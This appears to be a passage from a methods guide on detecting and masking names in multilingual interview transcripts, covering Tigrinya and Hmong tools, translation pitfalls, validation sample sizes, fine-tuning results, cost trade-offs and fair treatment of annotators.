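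A team studying Tigrinya could start from XLM-R, but its tokenizer splits Tigrinya into 3.13 tokens per word. In *Expanding the Lexicon of Ge'ez Based African Languages*, Teklehaymanot, Yadeta and Nejdl (2026) added 30,000 word pieces in the Ge'ez script, which reduced this to 1.69. After more pretraining on Amharic and Tigrinya text, their model's F1 for whole names in Tigrinya was 4.6 points higher than XLM-R's, although they ran XLM-R only once for this comparison. Without the extra pretraining, the new word pieces lowered accuracy on the words XLM-R had split most from 94.6% to about 87%. A small team is better off using an existing Tigrinya encoder than changing a tokenizer.

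Prompting a language model takes the least preparation. *Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech* (2026) used one to extract the names of people who spoke at local government meetings, and compared its answers with those of research assistants. For last names, precision was 78% and recall was 84%. The model gave names for 128 speakers for whom the assistants had found none, and gave no name for 74 speakers whom the assistants had named.

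The study treats those 74 as a minor problem because speakers without a name drop out of the demographic analysis and so "do not introduce bias". That is true only if the model misses names equally often in every group, which an overall recall of 84% does not show. The researchers in the invented study would also have to check that participants had agreed to have their transcripts sent to a commercial model before sending any.

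### What translation does to names

Translating everything into English gives researchers the most tools to work with, but translation can easily lose names. For Tigrinya, Gaim and Park found that translation systems still often mistranslated or left out words. A system can translate the name Selam as "peace" or the Hmong surname Vaj as "garden", since each is also an ordinary word, and the English recognizer would then have no name to find. Even when the recognizer finds a name, somebody has to locate it in the original transcript before masking it there.

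Modern language models translate much more fluently, but they may still change names. Baroud, Otto and colleagues (2026) built *MultiGraSCCo*, a medical anonymization benchmark in ten languages, by having GPT-4.1 translate 63 German clinical texts with invented patients. Tags marked each piece of personal information, and the team told the model to replace the names of people, streets, cities and institutions with ones that suited the target country. The translations kept 99.76% of the tags, after up to ten retries for any document with the wrong number of tags. Native speakers with medical training rated the adapted names 6.39 out of 7.

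Replacing names during translation works well for building test data, since the benchmark contains realistic names from ten languages and exposes nobody. But it would make a translation useless for studying whom and what people talk about, because the text would be full of plausible names that no participant had mentioned, and counting the tags would reveal almost none of these errors. Some replacements were also implausible, such as two English towns much too far apart for the story. An ordinary translation prompt does not include an instruction to replace names, but researchers should still add one to keep names exactly as they are, and someone who reads both languages should compare a sample.

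Gilliéron and Hoppe (2026) point out in *Navigating Power and Language* that a translated transcript can lose shades of meaning, which affects both the analysis and what readers understand. The hypothetical study should therefore analyse the original Tigrinya and Hmong transcripts and use English versions only for team discussion.

### The validation sample

Whichever route the researchers choose, they need a validation sample for each language to find out how many names the tool misses. They have to draw it from the transcripts, because the tool's output doesn't include the missed names. Suppose a set of pages contains 100 names, and the tool marks 63 spans, of which 60 are correct. Someone who checks only those 63 spans will find that 95% are right and may conclude that the tool works well, even though it missed 40 names.

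The sample size depends on the number of true name mentions, not the number of pages or words. To estimate a recall near $R$ to within a margin $E$, with 95% confidence, the researchers need

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,R\,(1-R)}{E^2}$$

mentions. For a recall near 0.80 and a margin of 5 points, that is 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.0025, or 246.

This assumes that each mention is independent of the others. In interviews the same names recur and errors cluster on particular names, so ten mentions of Vaj provide less information than ten different names. The design effect corrects for this:

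$$\text{deff} = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

Here $m$ is the average number of sampled mentions per interview, and $\rho$ measures how alike the results are within an interview, from 0 (no more than by chance) to 1 (identical). With about 7.4 mentions from each of 60 interviews and a $\rho$ of 0.125, the design effect is 1.8, so the researchers need 246 × 1.8, or about 443, mentions.

| Expected recall | Margin | Independent mentions | With a design effect of 1.8 |
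|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 10 points | 62 | 111 |
| 0.80 | 5 points | 246 | 443 |
| 0.90 | 5 points | 139 | 249 |
| 0.95 | 2 points | 457 | 822 |

These numbers apply to each group separately, so a study that wants one figure for Tigrinya speakers and another for people with Eritrean names who chose English needs 443 mentions for each group. If each group's recall has a margin of 5 points, the difference between the two recalls has a margin of about 7, so the study could easily miss a real gap of 5 points. Estimating the difference to within 5 points takes about 885 mentions per group.

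In the invented study, a 500-word page contains 2.5 name mentions on average, so collecting 443 mentions takes about 177 pages, or 89,000 words, per language. The researchers should select these pages at random from all 60 interviews. Some pages will have no names, but the annotators still have to read them, because the tool may have missed every name on a page where it found none. If the researchers deliberately pick more pages of one kind, they should record each page's chance of selection, because the methods for correcting biased counts require it.

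Three precautions reduce bias in the estimate. Annotators should not see the tool's suggestions, since people tend to accept them. Researchers should set the test pages aside before adjusting any prompt, threshold or model, and use other labelled pages to make those adjustments. Someone should also listen to a few randomly chosen stretches of each recording and list the names, because checking transcripts alone can't detect names lost in transcription.

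### What a hundred labelled texts can buy

If a tool does badly on the validation sample, researchers can label more text and fine-tune a model on it, and even small sets can help. Uppala fine-tuned XLM-R on increasing numbers of labelled texts and compared it with OpenAI's Privacy Filter, which had no further training. The French, German and Spanish texts are synthetic customer-support messages, and the English ones are synthetic texts of three kinds. The table shows F1 for all personal information together.

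| Test | Privacy Filter | XLM-R, 100 texts | XLM-R, 500 texts | XLM-R, 1,000 texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.620 | 0.756 | 0.870 | 0.876 |
| German | 0.601 | 0.828 | 0.886 | 0.893 |
| Spanish | 0.645 | 0.760 | 0.849 | 0.863 |
| English, mixed personal data | 0.855 | 0.634 | 0.888 | 0.919 |
| English, financial | 0.554 | 0.288 | 0.676 | 0.732 |
| English, medical | 0.464 | 0.358 | 0.444 | 0.473 |

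With 100 labelled texts, XLM-R beat the filter in French, German and Spanish. It needed about 500 in English and 1,000 for medical text, where it only narrowly beat the filter. When few texts were labelled, labels that only marked personal information worked much better than labels that also gave its type. With 100 of the mixed English texts, F1 was 0.634 with the simple labels and 0.360 with 17 types. A team that only needs to remove names can therefore save effort by not labelling them by type.

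Fine-tuning on 100 labels may help less than the table suggests. Uppala describes scoring the filter on exact boundaries but XLM-R on any overlap, which may account for part of the difference. The filter's recall on Spanish was already 0.805 and its precision only 0.538, so XLM-R may have scored higher by raising fewer false alarms, but this can't be checked because the fine-tuned models have only F1 scores. Uppala did not test fine-tuning in a non-Latin script, and real interviews are messier than synthetic messages.

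Baroud and colleagues' benchmark gives similar evidence for more languages. The encoder mmBERT, trained only on German texts, reached F1 scores between 0.72 and 0.80 on the nine other languages. Adding a quarter of the target language's training data, about 400 labelled items, raised F1 to between 0.83 and 0.86. The texts are translations of the same documents, so the German training data was more similar to the test data than any outside source would be to a set of interviews.

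Another option is to have a language model write the training data. Kamath and Vajjala (2025), in *Does Synthetic Data Help Named Entity Recognition for Low-Resource Languages?*, tried this in 11 languages. They showed a model ten human-labelled sentences and asked for 20 new ones, repeating this 250 times with different examples. They then trained XLM-R on the results and compared it with XLM-R trained on human labels. As few as 100 human-labelled sentences gave better results than much larger synthetic sets, and adding synthetic data mostly stopped helping after about 1,000 sentences. This setup gave the synthetic data an advantage, because the examples came from the full human-labelled training set. A team with only a handful of labelled sentences would have less varied examples.

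Kamath and Vajjala also found that a model already trained on a related language usually got worse after further training on synthetic data. Their abstract recommends combining such a model with a little human-labelled data and describes this as always better, but the main text reports that human-labelled data improved the related-language model only in Kinyarwanda and Yoruba.

For the invented study, this suggests labelling a few hundred pages of Tigrinya interviews and adding them to the existing news data. No closely related language has labelled data that could be used for Hmong, and synthetic Hmong sentences from a model untested in Hmong would be a poor substitute.

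### Thresholds, human review and manual work

Suppose the validation sample gives the invented results below, each based on 443 mentions with a design effect of 1.8.

| Language | Recall (95% interval) | For the comparison of clinics | For sharing transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.93 (0.90–0.96) | Use the tool and correct the counts | A person reads each transcript, with the tool's marks |
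| Spanish | 0.90 (0.86–0.94) | Use the tool and correct the counts | The same |
| Tigrinya | 0.72 (0.66–0.78) | Label more pages, fine-tune and test again | The same, after fine-tuning |
| Hmong | 0.45 (0.39–0.51) | Mark the names by hand | Mark the names by hand |

Lowering the detection threshold is the easiest way to find more names. Suppose a fine-tuned Tigrinya tool has a recall of 0.80 and a precision of 0.90, and a lower threshold changes these to 0.90 and 0.55. Among 2,400 mentions, the tool would find 240 more names but mark 3,927 spans instead of 2,133. Checking the 1,794 extra spans at ten seconds each would take about five hours, which is worthwhile. But the tool would still miss 240 names, and checking the marked spans wouldn't reveal them. A lower threshold also doesn't help with names that the model scores near zero or that were garbled in transcription. Researchers should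 choose the threshold separately for each language, using pages outside the test set.

Even the English tool misses too many names to be used alone on transcripts that will be shared. With 40 mentions in each transcript, a recall of 0.93 would leave at least one name in about 94% of transcripts if errors were independent, and in a large share even if they clustered. Someone has to read every transcript before release. The tool still helps by marking most names, although readers may then pay less attention to the unmarked text. If reading every transcript is too expensive, the researchers can share them only with scholars who sign a confidentiality agreement.

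For a language like Hmong, where people must read everything anyway, the tool adds little. If an annotator reads 4,000 words an hour, marking all 480,000 words of Hmong takes 120 hours. Having two people label a validation sample of 89,000 words would take about 44 hours, only to measure how poorly the tool performs. At $30 an hour, the validation would cost about $1,300 and marking the full text by hand would cost $3,600. For a study of 60 interviews, it is sensible to drop the automation. For 6,000 interviews, it would not be, and the cost of building a Hmong recognizer would start to look reasonable.

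### Leaving a language out

The budget may not cover the $3,600, and leaving Hmong out is defensible. The study may be more useful with three languages that the team can handle well than with four that it handles poorly. Leaving Hmong out may also protect participants. In a small community, readers can often recognise a person from a clan, a clinic and an age, so releasing a badly de-identified transcript does more harm than withholding it.

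But leaving a language out changes the result. If the excluded group is a share $w$ of the full sample, the error in an average is

$$w\,(\mu_{\text{kept}} - \mu_{\text{excluded}})$$

where the two $\mu$ are the averages in the groups the study keeps and excludes. Suppose 60% of Hmong speakers name a clinic outside the city, compared with 30% of everyone else. Hmong interviews are a quarter of the total, so the true figure for all participants is 37.5%. Without them it is 30%, which is 7.5 points too low.

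Including Hmong interviews but analyzing them with a poor tool is hardly better than leaving them out. If the tool catches the clinic in only 45% of the Hmong interviews that name one, but in all such interviews in other languages, the study would report 29%. That figure is as wrong as the one without Hmong, but it looks complete. If researchers exclude Hmong interviews and disclose this, readers at least know whom the 30% describes.

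The researchers can often afford a middle course, in which people read 20 randomly chosen Hmong interviews. This takes 40 hours and costs about $1,200. The estimate for all participants then has no systematic error from the Hmong interviews, although the small sample adds a margin of error of about 5 points. The researchers can also keep the Hmong interviews in the analysis but leave them out of the shared archive.

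Interviewing Hmong speakers in English would also avoid the problem, but it would exclude those who speak little English and affect what the others say. Gilliéron and Hoppe, who interviewed people in Morocco and Turkey in languages that were foreign to one or both sides, note that people may struggle to tell their story fully in a foreign language. Someone who would describe a relative's illness at length in Hmong might mention it briefly in English and use fewer names.

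### Paying and crediting annotators

All of this depends on people who read Tigrinya and Hmong, and research projects have often treated such people badly. Ousidhoum, Beloucif and Mohammad (2024), in *Building Better*, surveyed 81 researchers and annotators who work on languages with few resources. More than two thirds had at least once gone without proper credit for their work. Some had been offered company merchandise for months of labour, or told that helping their language was reward enough. The respondents chose to take part, so the true share may be lower.

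Ousidhoum and colleagues recommend paying annotators, ideally under a contract, and agreeing on authorship before the work starts. They would let annotators earn co-authorship by helping to design the labelling, analysing errors in their language or writing part of the paper. In the invented study, the Hmong annotators will decide what counts as a name when a speaker uses only a clan name or only a title. These decisions shape the results, so the annotators have a good claim to authorship.

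Awobade and colleagues paid $10 to $50 an hour for transcription, depending on experience and difficulty. Baroud and colleagues paid €10 for each document that a doctor or medical student rated. Hourly pay is fairer here, because a page of Tigrinya dialogue, with its interruptions and half-finished sentences, can take much longer than a page of tidy prose.

Researchers should also match annotators to dialects. Ousidhoum and colleagues criticise projects that recruit people from roughly the right region and treat several varieties as one language. Tigrinya differs between Eritrea and Ethiopia, and Hmong in the United States has two main varieties, White and Green.

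In a city with a few thousand Hmong speakers, an annotator hired from the community may know the speaker in a transcript or someone the speaker mentions. Annotators should sign the same confidentiality agreement as the researchers and return any transcript whose speaker they recognise. For sensitive topics, the team can hire annotators from another city.

### What to report

Readers can judge the findings only if the researchers publish enough about the languages, the tools and the errors. The report of a study like this one should include:

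- the number of interviews in each language, dialect and script, and the participants' communities where they differ from the interview language;
- any language or group that the study left out, the reason, and the population that the results describe;
- who or what transcribed the recordings, and how many names the transcripts lost or misspelled in the stretches that someone checked against the audio;
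- whether anyone translated the transcripts before looking for names, with which system and prompt, and whether the names stayed the same;
- the name, version and date of each tool or model, with its prompt and its threshold for each language;
- the labelling rules, including what counts as a name, and how often the annotators agreed;
- how the researchers drew the validation sample, with the number of true name mentions in each language and group;
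- precision and recall for each language and group, with confidence intervals that allow for repeated names, and the scoring rule (exact or overlapping);
- the main results before and after correction for the tool's errors;
- for shared transcripts, the share in which a final reader still found a name;
- the annotators' languages and backgrounds, their pay, and how the study credited them.
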